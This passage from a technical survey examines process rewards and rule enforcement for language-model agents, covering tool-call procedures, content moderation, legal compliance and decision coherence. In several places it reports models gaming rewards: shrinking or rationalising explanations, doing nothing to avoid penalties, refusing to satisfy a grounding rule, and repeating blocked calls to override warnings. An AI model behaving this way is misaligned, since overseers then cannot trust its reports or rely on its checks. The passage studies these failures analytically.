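For each task, a program carries out the procedure and records a reference trace. It then generates six layers of rules from that trace.

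| Layer | What the rules check | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the wrong one | 2 |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | It copies given values into its calls correctly | 1.5 |
| 3. Overall order | The whole reference sequence appears in order | 4 |
| 4. Local order | Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3 |
| 5. Call counts | It makes each call the right number of times | 3 |
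| 6. Exact arguments | All values are right, including computed ones | 1 |

Layers 3 to 5 carry about 73% of the total weight. The last layer has little weight because one early arithmetic mistake would otherwise spoil every later check. A skipped call typically breaks rules in several layers, so it reduces the reward more here than in the three-rule example.

But generating the rules from a single trace removes much of the freedom that precedence rules allow. Suppose the list is 8, 3, 46. The reference trace calls the even tool, then the odd tool, then the even tool again. An agent that handles both even numbers first makes the same calls and gets the same total, but it breaks the rule about overall order.

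Many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's order violations were probably harmless reorderings, or calls made together that the reference makes one at a time. Without any enforcement, it passed only 15% of the checks on overall order, but it passed about 95% of those on branches and call counts and 96% of those on exact arguments, and it gave the right answer in 94% of runs. It could hardly have passed the other checks if it had skipped much of the work. Elkoussy and Perez instead attribute many order violations to models falling back on memory when the procedure becomes laborious. That explanation fits poorly with tools whose outputs a model has no reason to remember.

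### What a different order costs in training

The training reward has three parts:

R = 0.5 × C + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness

The answer score is 1 if the answer is right, 0.1 if it is wrong but in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Closeness is e^(−d), where d is the total weight of the edits needed to turn the agent's trace into the reference trace. Adding a call, removing a call or replacing its tool counts as 1, and correcting a call's arguments counts as 0.5. If an agent calls two correct tools but gives one of them the wrong argument and makes an unnecessary call between them, d is 1.5 and closeness is 0.22.

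The closeness term penalises valid alternatives. Swapping two neighbouring calls to different tools gives d = 2, which reduces closeness from 1 to 0.14 and the reward by 0.22. Breaking the rule about overall order lowers the reward by about another 0.04 if the weights add up to 46.5, as in one of the published tasks. A harmless swap can therefore lower the reward more than a wrong answer after a perfect trace, which lowers it by 0.225. Removing the closeness term would not fully solve the problem, because the compliance rules come from the same trace that is used to measure closeness.

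This strictness is appropriate where the law fixes the order. Elsewhere, *EnvFactory* (2026) notes, an agent can often make independent lookups in any order. The reward in *EnvFactory* also compares the final state of the database with the expected one.

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue against using reference traces at all. Their reward checks whether the agent's tool calls are well formed, use real tools with valid arguments and run without errors, and whether the answer is right. They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and tested it on tasks that needed up to six calls.

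| Reward | All tasks | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity to a reference trace | 67.5% | 90.0% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% |
| TIER without the check that calls run | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
| TIER | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the reference-trace reward failed because it penalised valid alternatives. The third row casts doubt on this, since a reward that used no reference trace failed in almost the same way. The result is better evidence that detailed feedback on each call matters. TIER would be a poor choice for mandatory procedures because it gives full reward to any working sequence of calls that reaches the right answer, even one that skips a required check.

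### Training on 300 short procedures

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per task. The 300 training examples came from 15 simplified patterns, most of them needing three to seven calls. They kept two other patterns for testing.

| Test cases | Number | Accuracy | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
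| The same, some with extra calls at the start or end | 100 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.619 → 0.769 |
| Two patterns absent from training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Trained patterns with renamed tools | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark of longer procedures | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The gains of 38 and 17.5 points come from the third row, where the number of correct answers rose from 3 to 18. With renamed tools, accuracy rose by the same amount, but compliance rose by only 12.5 points. The model had therefore learned more than particular tool names or sequences. On the full benchmark, it also stopped making long series of useless calls, and its average fell from 50.5 to 9.1 calls per run.

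Elkoussy and Perez think their best evidence of a general skill is the improvement on a benchmark procedure that shares no structure or specialised tools with the training examples. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, but the result comes from a single procedure with 30 test cases.

Results on some patterns got worse. On a small nested loop, one of the trained patterns, correct answers fell from 6 of 7 to 1 of 7, and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez say that the untrained model had passed almost by accident, with very short traces that never carried out the loop. This explanation is hard to reconcile with six correct answers and near-perfect compliance under rules that count the calls. On another trained pattern, accuracy rose by 5.6 points while compliance fell by 20 points.

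### Whether the process reward caused the gains

Elkoussy and Perez don't report any run trained on answers alone or with any other part of the reward left out, so their results don't establish which part produced the improvement. Accuracy, compliance and closeness rose together during training, which makes it unlikely that the model was exploiting one part of the reward at the expense of the others.

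Training on answers alone might have taught much of the same procedure. Every call in these tasks contributes to the final number, and the model can't guess what the tools will return, so an agent that skips a call will usually get the answer wrong. But a contraindication check, like the bank's ownership check, rarely changes the result.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared agents trained only on the outcome with agents also penalized for each rule violation. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, the rules were to verify a precondition before acting, to read data before changing it, and not to repeat a request that someone had just refused. Breaking these rules did not affect whether an agent completed the task. Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. With the penalty, nearly every attempt was free of violations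 and the success rate remained high. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their method applies the penalty to the words of the call that broke the rule and gives a small credit when the agent meets a precondition. It also normalises the outcome and rule scores separately before combining them, so that neither dominates. The penalty did not work reliably without the credit and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, so the improvement should be attributed to the whole method. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. The agent learned to do nothing, which breaks no rule against acting too soon, as with the empty trace in the earlier table.

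They also trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer and the rules forbid destructive ones. Violations fell from 3.71 per attempt with outcome-only training to 0.66 with the penalty. The success rates were 12% and 10%, respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent rarely completed these tasks under either reward, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the penalty affects a competent agent.

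### Blocking calls while the agent works

AgentLTL can also check each call before it runs. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven untrained models under two forms of enforcement. With warnings, the program blocks a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. With stopping, it also blocks the repeat and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

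| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Warnings | Stopping | Accuracy: no enforcement | Warnings | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |
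| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |

Warnings improved compliance in five of the seven models but reduced accuracy in five. Average accuracy still rose by 2 points, entirely because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stopping the run reduced accuracy in all seven models. In three of them, it also produced the lowest compliance of the three conditions, because a run that ends early leaves later steps undone.

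DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have had a working method that broke the order rules. With warnings, it passed 66% of the checks on overall order, up from 15%, but its score on exact arguments fell from 96% to 76%. The interruptions may have made it lose track of its intermediate results. This loss of accuracy likely has a different cause from the one Schabert and Peters found with step-by-step delivery, which removed shortcuts that led to right answers.

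Models rarely overrode a warning by repeating the blocked call. They did so in about 4% of cases involving arguments and 1% of those involving overall order. Even so, a mandatory check needs a block that the model cannot override. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system with a mathematical proof that every run it allows to finish normally complies with the specified rules. Stopping a run can also do harm, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge. If a rule ends a run after the agent has cancelled a patient's old prescription but before the agent has issued the new one, the patient is left without a prescription.

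### Answers supported by tool outputs

A rule can also apply to the final answer. Elkoussy and Perez wrote one that requires every file, function or other identifier named in an answer to appear in something the agent read:

for every e in entities(answer): e is in entities(tool outputs)

Three models answered questions about where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public software projects. The models could list directories and open files, and the questions produced 1,917 usable traces. Under the ordinary prompt, the two larger models were right about half the time, but none of their correct answers satisfied the rule.

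The models may not have answered from memory every time. An agent also failed the rule if it found the right file in a directory listing but didn't open it, or if it read the relevant code but mentioned one extra name that it hadn't seen. One long answer failed even though 53 of its 76 names had support. The models were also right less often on the most popular projects (24%) than on the least popular (52%). If they were mainly recalling their training, they should have done better on the popular ones, though those projects are also larger and harder to search.

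Useless or wrong answers can also satisfy the rule. A refusal satisfies it automatically because it names nothing. When a stricter prompt told the models to use only what they had read or else decline to answer, 92% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B were refusals. An agent can also open the wrong file and name it, and the answer will pass because the file appears in the trace.

A judge model given the whole trace rated 6.4% of the answers as fully supported, whereas the rule passed 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but largely because both rejected most answers, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a judge model instead of a fixed rule in its training reward, and withholds full credit from plausible answers that lack tool evidence. A judge model can assess whether a passage supports a claim, which name matching cannot, but it reintroduces the errors that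 fixed rules were meant to avoid.

### Rules about how an agent uses a result

An agent might follow a rule to check contraindications before recommending a drug, learn that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and still recommend penicillin. AgentLTL can also express a rule against recommending any drug to which the check found an allergy, because its formulas can refer to the results of calls as well as their names. The branching and argument rules in the arithmetic tasks are similar, since the right response to each result is fixed.

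The right response to many clinical results depends on the rest of the case. If the check finds mildly reduced kidney function, a doctor may lower the dose, choose another drug or accept the risk. Checking tool calls against a fixed rule can't show whether the agent chose sensibly among these options.

Someone also has to write the rules. The arithmetic benchmark generates them automatically because a program can already carry out every procedure, but a hospital or bank would need experts to translate its policies into rules. *MANTRA* generates machine-checkable compliance tests from written manuals, which could reduce this work. An expert would still need to compare the generated rules with the manual before using them as a reward, because training would reinforce a mistranslated rule as strongly as a correct one. Elkoussy and Perez did not study the effect of incorrect rules.

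## Content moderation: training on rules as well as verdicts

Content moderators at a social network decide which posts may stay up by applying a written policy. Their work resembles compliance decisions at a bank or an insurer, which also require applying particular rules to the facts of a case. As in clinical reasoning, there is seldom a log of the steps, so developers who want to reward them have to score the model's written reasoning. Teams at Meta and the bank Capital One have tried this. Meta's moderation models reached noticeably better verdicts, but at Capital One the reasoning score made little difference to accuracy. Neither result establishes that the models apply the right rules.

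### One photo and several rules

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the public policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and 92 relations that determine how the rules combine. Some rules concern a post's content, others its setting (such as the audience) or its purpose. The examples below come from an invented policy that bans photos of severe injuries.

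| Relation | Effect | Example | Number in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One rule cancels another's effect | A severe injury is allowed if the post teaches road safety | 31 |
| Threshold shift | One rule makes another stricter or looser | On a children's page, the ban also covers minor injuries | 24 |
| Gating | One rule applies only if another is satisfied | A post that qualifies for the safety exception needs a warning screen | 13 |
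| Independent | Neither rule affects the other | A separate rule bans home addresses | 24 |

Suppose a charity posts a photo of a badly injured driver with a caption about seat belts. One model recognises that the injury is severe enough to fall under the ban, but allows the post under the safety exception. Another model decides that the injury is minor and also allows the post. Both verdicts are right, but the second model applied the wrong clause. If someone reposts the photo with a caption mocking the driver, the first model will remove it and the second will leave it up. If the photo has no caption, its purpose is unknown, so a careful moderator would ask for more information before deciding.

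Lu and colleagues tested these abilities separately on 2,166 posts that combine an image with text. Models had to identify which rules a post triggers, work out the relations from the policy text, and judge whether the post contains enough information for a decision. If it didn't, the models then received the missing audience and purpose and gave a verdict. The scores are macro F1, except in the last column, which gives the share of posts the model judged correctly under every audience and purpose tested.

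| Model | Rules | Relations | Enough information? | Verdict | Right in every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4% |
| LLaVAGuard-7B (a safety model) | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8% |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2% |

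Scores for identifying rules and for verdicts are fairly close. GPT-5.4 scored 7 points higher on verdicts, Gemini 3.1 scored 6 points higher on rules, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored the same on both. The gap between verdicts and relations is wider, at 26 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45 for LLaVAGuard-7B. A model can therefore reach a fair number of correct verdicts even if it can't explain how the policy's clauses fit together.

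These averages come from separate questions, so they don't show how often a model reached a correct verdict using the wrong rule. A breakdown of the verdicts gives more direct evidence. InternVL3.5-8B was right 99.5% of the time when the added context made a post a violation, but only 22.4% of the time when the context made it acceptable. The model forbade most posts in both cases, so many of its correct verdicts did not depend on the policy's exceptions.

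The models also struggled to judge whether a post contains enough information. GPT-5.4 scored 51.7 on this test, where random guessing would score about 50. Lack of access to the rules was not the main obstacle, since giving the models the list of rules and relations raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8.

### Why moderation has no compiler

A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests can check what the code does. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that moderation has no comparable "safety compiler" to check a model's reasoning. For example, no program can reliably tell whether a caption mocks a victim or warns other drivers.

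Human labels are a slow substitute. At Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred examples and then train expert reviewers, which takes a couple of months. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need correction. Labelling every step as well as every verdict would take even more work.

If a model had to state which rules a post triggers, software could apply the overrides and thresholds and reject any verdict that didn't follow. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes something similar for law, in which a model translates a statute into code and earns a reward when formal checks confirm that the code is consistent and preserves the statute's exceptions. But such checks cover the rules and would miss factual errors. If the model wrongly recorded that the charity's photo showed a minor injury, the software would accept the resulting verdict.

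Breaking the facts into simple questions makes them easier to check. On one task, Liu, Lu and colleagues had the model give a first verdict, answer questions such as whether the post contained a web address, and then give a final verdict. When they ranked posts by the model's confidence in the final verdict, it found 59% of violations at a precision of 90% (nine in ten flagged posts were real violations). Without the questions, it found 5%.

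### What happened when only the verdict counted

The Meta team used GRPO to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three moderation tasks. It prompted the models to apply each policy in turn and then reach a conclusion. When the team rewarded the final label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often contained almost nothing before the verdict. Accuracy soon stopped improving. The team had also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have made this collapse easier.

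Shorter explanations also made the model look more truthful, because they contained fewer claims that could be false. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of the explanation's length. An explanation with ten claims will then contain at least one error 65% of the time, compared with 19% for an explanation with two claims.

Starting with SFT kept the explanations organised, but they contained more factual errors. Liu, Lu and colleagues think the model was writing plausible justifications for the label it expected to be correct. Without SFT, the model increasingly ignored or misread its instructions. Automatic judges measured both kinds of error, so the exact rates depend on the judges used.

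### Adding a rubric

To keep the model reasoning, the team gave equal weight to four scores:

R = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.25 × format + 0.25 × length + 0.25 × rubric

The length score rewards explanations whose length falls within a target range. The rubric score, which comes from a judge model or human annotations, measures whether the reasoning follows the policy and applies the task's criteria correctly. One question for the judge is whether the reasoning compared two profile pictures as the rubric requires.

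The table shows results on one task, with the published uncertainty intervals.

| Reward | F1, Qwen3-8B | F1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Plus length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Plus length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Rewarding longer output alone did not improve Qwen3-8B's performance. Adding the rubric raised its F1 by 0.12, and both precision and recall (the share of violations found) improved. The intervals overlap, but both models' scores moved in the same direction.

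It is unclear how much the rubric would help a better-trained model. In another experiment on the same task, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.87, and Liu, Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Raising the batch size (the amount of data behind each training update) from 128 to 1,024 also increased the share of violations found at 90% precision from 18% to 81%. Some of the rubric's benefit may therefore have come from stabilising a training run that was working poorly.

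The evidence about the model's reasoning is weaker. The rubric score kept rising after the accuracy score levelled off, but the model was being trained to raise the rubric score. The team didn't report how often an independent reviewer found that the final model had applied the right clause.

The equal weights are also a problem because they can give a wrong verdict the same reward as a correct one. If every score runs from 0 to 1, a correct verdict with a rubric score of 0 and full marks for format and length earns 0.75. A wrong verdict with full marks for everything else also earns 0.75, so GRPO would reinforce the two equally.

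### When one score swamps another

The imbalance becomes worse if the scores have different ranges. Suppose a developer adds a judge's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5, to a verdict score of 0 or 1. GRPO normally adds the scores, then normalises the total within the group. The last column shows the alternative, which normalises each score separately before adding them.

| Rollout | Verdict score | Reasoning rating | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage from separate normalisation |
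|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, poor reasoning | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.73 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| Wrong, polished reasoning | 0 | 5 | 5 | +0.73 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Right, polished reasoning | 1 | 5 | 6 | +1.21 | +1 + 1 = +2 |
| Wrong, poor reasoning | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.21 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The usual method reinforces the wrong verdict in the second row and discourages the correct one in the first, because the rating varies four times as much as the verdict score and so largely determines the total. Normalising the two scores separately gives them equal influence. If the developer then doubles the weight of the verdict, the first rollout gets +1 and the second −1.

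Rescaling the rating to run from 0 to 1 would also fix this example. But the spread of each score differs between groups and changes during training, so no fixed scale works everywhere.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced separate normalisation for GRPO. The method adds the normalised scores, then normalises the sum across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow as developers add more rewards. It is mainly meant to preserve information that ordinary GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and each can earn one point for its verdict and one for its reasoning. If one rollout earns nothing, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one point or two. With separate normalisation, earning both points gives twice the advantage of earning one.

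Normalising the verdict and reasoning scores separately does not resolve every conflict between them. In the first two rows above, the two scores cancel exactly, so the model would learn nothing from either rollout unless one score had more weight. Separate normalisation can also magnify trivial differences, as GUIDER's reward does when every answer is right, which gives a noisy judge too much influence.

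Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that a model may concentrate on an easy reward even when a harder one has more weight. To prevent this, they give the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold, which is a more general form of answer gating. In their tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, separate normalisation generally gave better results than ordinary GRPO. They didn't test whether models followed a policy.

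### A quality score inside the correctness reward

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied separate normalisation to policy checking at Capital One. Its model takes a user's message to an AI system and a list of policies, and decides whether the message complies with each policy. Because the policies are part of the input, a company can change them without retraining the model. The model can choose which policies to reason about, since reasoning about all of them is slow.

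The training uses three scores, each normalised separately. One covers format, one covers whether the model reasoned when it should have, and one covers correctness. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, also rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. Kazemi Rad and colleagues chose not to make this rating a fourth score. They convert it into a factor that multiplies the correctness score:

factor = 1 + 0.25 × (rating − 3)

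A rating of 1 gives 0.5, a rating of 3 gives 1, and a rating of 5 gives 1.5.

The correctness score depends on whether reasoning helped. When the model reasons about a policy, the system also samples a verdict without reasoning and compares the two verdicts. The table gives the final correctness score after applying the factor and two limits on it.

| Effect of reasoning | Rating 1 | Rating 3 | Rating 5 |
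|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong verdict | +0.75 | +1.50 | +2.25 |
| Made no difference to a right verdict, hard case | +0.50 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Made no difference to a right verdict, easy case | +0.40 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Made no difference to a wrong verdict | −1.13 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Spoiled a right verdict | −1.88 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

One limit prevents good writing from reducing the penalty for a wrong verdict. The other prevents the model from earning extra reward for polished reasoning it didn't need. A correct verdict on an easy case earns 1.00 without reasoning and 0.80 with it.

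This design avoids the swamping problem because reasoning quality cannot turn a wrong verdict into a positive score. But a correct verdict with the worst possible reasoning still receives a positive score, and training discourages that response only if other rollouts in the group score higher. A firm that considers such a verdict invalid would need a stricter scoring rule.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the quality factor and the comparison with unreasoned verdicts by training a Gemma model with both, either or neither. With neither, the model reached an F1 of about 80 per policy but reasoned about nearly every policy. The quality factor alone gave much the same result. With only the comparison, the model reasoned about 25% of policies and F1 fell to 78.1. With both, it reasoned about 37% and F1 returned to 80.0. The quality factor therefore seems to have recovered accuracy lost by reasoning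 less, though part of that recovery may have come from the model reasoning more often. No run isolated the effect of separate normalisation, and the experiment measured verdicts and the amount of reasoning but did not test whether the reasoning was sounder.

By the end of training, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the Gemma model used it and made a right one wrong in about 17%. For a Nemotron model, the figures were 20% and 18%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

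When allowed to decide whether to reason, the original Gemma model did so for 22% of policies. This fell to 0.4% after SFT, then rose to 32% after reinforcement learning. F1 rose at each stage, from 74.8 to 76.5 to 80.1, so F1 alone would not have revealed the drop in reasoning after SFT. The test policies were absent from training, but the same automated process generated both sets, so results on a company's real policies could be worse.

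### Legal and financial compliance

We have so far found no model that was trained by reinforcement learning to make legal or financial compliance decisions and then tested on its procedure separately from its verdict. A brief search for models trained this way to review cases for money laundering also found none. That search did not cover credit decisions.

In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) come close to training on rules as well as verdicts, but they reward only the verdict. Their model reads a case and decides whether a law permits it, prohibits it or doesn't apply. The laws are the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act, and HIPAA, which protects medical records in the United States. The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

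| Training | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Questions about the facts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| SFT | 91.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 71.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 75.3% |

Most of the improvement in verdicts came from supervised fine-tuning. The published percentages and test-set sizes imply that reinforcement learning added only four correct verdicts among about 1,270 cases, and the gain on HIPAA was one case. A model that always answered "prohibited" would score about 78% on the GDPR cases, so accuracy there is less impressive than it looks.

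The last column shows scores on multiple-choice questions about the facts, such as who sent the information. Reinforcement learning raised this score by 3.6 points, although the reward depended only on the verdict. Such a reward can therefore improve some of the abilities that a procedure needs. But Hu and colleagues asked these questions separately from the verdicts, so the results don't show whether the model used the facts or applied the right article of the law when it decided a case.

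Other legal and financial models are trained with rewards for reasoning, but on tasks that don't require them to carry out a prescribed compliance check. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) rewards accuracy, format and legal validity, which a judge model scores by comparing the response with the expected legal solution. *Fin-PRM* (2025) trains a process reward model for financial exam questions and reports better results with it than with an outcome reward.

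The nearest example is *JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict judgments in Chinese criminal cases. It rewards the chain from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence, and reports improvements in both reasoning and predictions. However, some of the reasoning measures follow the same four-step format as the training, which could favour the trained model even if its legal reasoning were no better. The study therefore gives more weight to results that don't depend on the format. In tests that altered decisive facts, the model was more sensitive to them after training, though it still failed in some cases.

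## Testing whether the stated procedure drives the decision

A model rewarded for reasoning that follows a required procedure may learn to write such reasoning for decisions it reached in some other way. A judge that only reads the text can't catch this, because the reasoning looks the same either way. But researchers can change one part of a case and check whether the decision responds as the stated procedure requires. They have used such tests to find that small models often act against the probabilities they state, and that training corrects much of this. They have also found that leading models sometimes explain a medical answer without mentioning what changed it.

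### Changing only the stakes

Many procedures require separate judgements about how likely something is and what to do given the consequences. The consequences should affect the action but not the estimate of likelihood. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep these judgements separate.

The three-step test uses ten records from each of 20 public datasets on subjects such as credit-card default, hospital readmission, machine failure and phishing websites. Each record is turned into a short description, and the model must choose whether to act or hold. Acting is right if a particular event occurs.

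1. The model reads the evidence and estimates the probability of the event, without seeing any actions or costs. It does this five times, and the average is its reference belief.
2. In a new conversation, it reads the same evidence along with the costs of the two possible mistakes. It states a probability again and chooses an action.
3. The researchers repeat the second step with other costs and other descriptions of the choice.

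If p is the probability of the event, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of acting unnecessarily. Holding has an expected cost of p × the cost of failing to act. The two are equal at

p* = cost of acting unnecessarily ÷ (cost of acting unnecessarily + cost of failing to act)

and the model should act if p is at or above p*.

One case concerns a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses and may drop out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold p* is 100 ÷ 1,100 = 0.091. Suppose the model's reference belief that the student will drop out is 0.80. The expected cost is 0.20 × 100 = 20 for offering support and 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 for holding off, so the model should offer support.

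Swapping the two costs raises p* to 0.909. The expected cost is then 200 for support and 80 for holding, so the model should hold, even though the student will probably drop out. Its stated probability should still be 0.80, because swapping the costs doesn't change the student's chance of dropping out. Here are four invented responses to the swapped costs.

| Stated probability | Action | Belief stayed the same | Action fits the stated probability | Action fits the reference belief |
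|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Hold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 | Support | Yes | No | No |
| 0.95 | Support | No | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | Hold | No | No | Yes |

If the model states 0.95 and offers support, a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the response, because the action follows from the number. Only a comparison with the reference belief shows that the estimate changed with the stakes. If the model states 0.95 and holds, the estimate is wrong and the action doesn't follow from it, but the action is still correct. A score for the action alone would rate this response the same as the fully coherent one.

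Yamin and colleagues therefore measured the two failures separately. Belief distortion is the average difference between the stated probability and the reference belief. Decision error is the share of actions that contradict the probability stated in the same response. Because a model's estimates vary from one attempt to the next, they also worked out how much distortion chance alone would produce, and removed it:

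excess distortion = √(distortion² − chance distortion²)

If the measured distortion is 0.10 and chance accounts for 0.06, the excess is 0.08.

### Training a model to act on its own belief

The training used supervised fine-tuning on target answers that each contained the model's own reference belief and the action with the lowest expected cost under that belief. The targets didn't depend on what actually happened to the student, so the training rewarded consistency rather than accuracy. A model that gave this student a 5% chance of dropping out would learn to keep saying 5% and to act accordingly.

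Some models learned a short format with only the probability and the action. Others learned to reason first, from training targets that had two parts. One part was the model's earlier reasoning about the evidence, with the final number set to the reference belief. The other was a cost calculation that a program had filled in.

To find out whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers kept five domains out of training, including wildfires and heart disease. They also described the stakes in eight ways, which fall into four groups. At a threshold of 0.091, the choices look like this:

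| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Protective action | Pay 100 for insurance against a loss of 1,100 |
| Hedge | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the event occurs |
| Certain or uncertain payment | Take 100 now, or 1,100 only if the event occurs |
| Ratio | Failing to act is ten times as costly as acting unnecessarily |

Each training run left out two of the eight descriptions. In half of the runs, the two made up a whole group, so the model had never seen that payoff structure. In the other half, the model had trained on a related description from the same group.

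The six models came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families and had roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. Before training, when the models were asked for a short answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its stated probability. Random choices would contradict it half the time. The stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than expected by chance once the costs appeared.

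Training in the short format reduced both excess distortion and decision error in every model, but the improvements carried over to new cases differently. Excess distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. New descriptions of the stakes raised it by at most 0.02, while new domains doubled or tripled it. Decision error changed little in new domains but rose substantially with new descriptions. When a whole group of descriptions was missing from training, 16% to 43% of actions still contradicted the stated probability, depending on the model. The models had partly learned to handle particular wordings, which is a concern for any firm whose policies change.

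Training with reasoning produced the most coherent decisions overall. Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when the description was familiar. However, prompting the untrained versions of these models to reason had already reduced their error to between 5% and 8%. When a whole group of descriptions was missing from training, three of the six trained models did worse than their untrained versions did with that prompt. Training seems to have replaced a fairly general skill with a narrower one in those three models.

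Low scores on both measures are good evidence against one kind of rationalisation, in which a model picks an action and then writes a probability to match. Such a model would have no decision error, but its stated probabilities would change with the stakes. The scores don't establish that the model works out its action from the probability it states. A more direct test would be to change the stated probability from 0.80 to 0.95 in a half-finished response and check whether the action changes to match. Yamin and colleagues varied the stakes but not the stated probability.

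### Declining to decide

Following a careful procedure also means recognising when the available information can't justify any action. In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model should still estimate the probability, but also identify the missing cost and decline to choose.

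| System | Correctly identified what was missing, if anything | Decision error on complete cases | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short answer | 11–43% | – | 30% at most |
| Trained, short answer | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| Trained, with reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% | Lower than with short answers |
| Two trained models in sequence | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of six models |

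(The ranges cover the six models.)

Half of the cases were complete, so a model that always answered "enough information" would have been right 50% of the time. All the untrained models scored below 50% with short answers.

One model had trouble diagnosing the problem and making the decision in the same response, so the setup in the last row uses two. A model trained on short answers checks whether the costs are complete and passes only the cases it judges complete to a model trained to reason about decisions.

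These results may overstate how well a trained model would notice a gap in ordinary work, because the prompt listed the possible gaps and asked which one applied. An agent reviewing a loan would have to notice the missing fact unprompted. The choices were also simple, with two actions and two costs. Many clinical decisions involve several treatments, with no agreed way to weigh their benefits against their harms.

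### Altering medical questions

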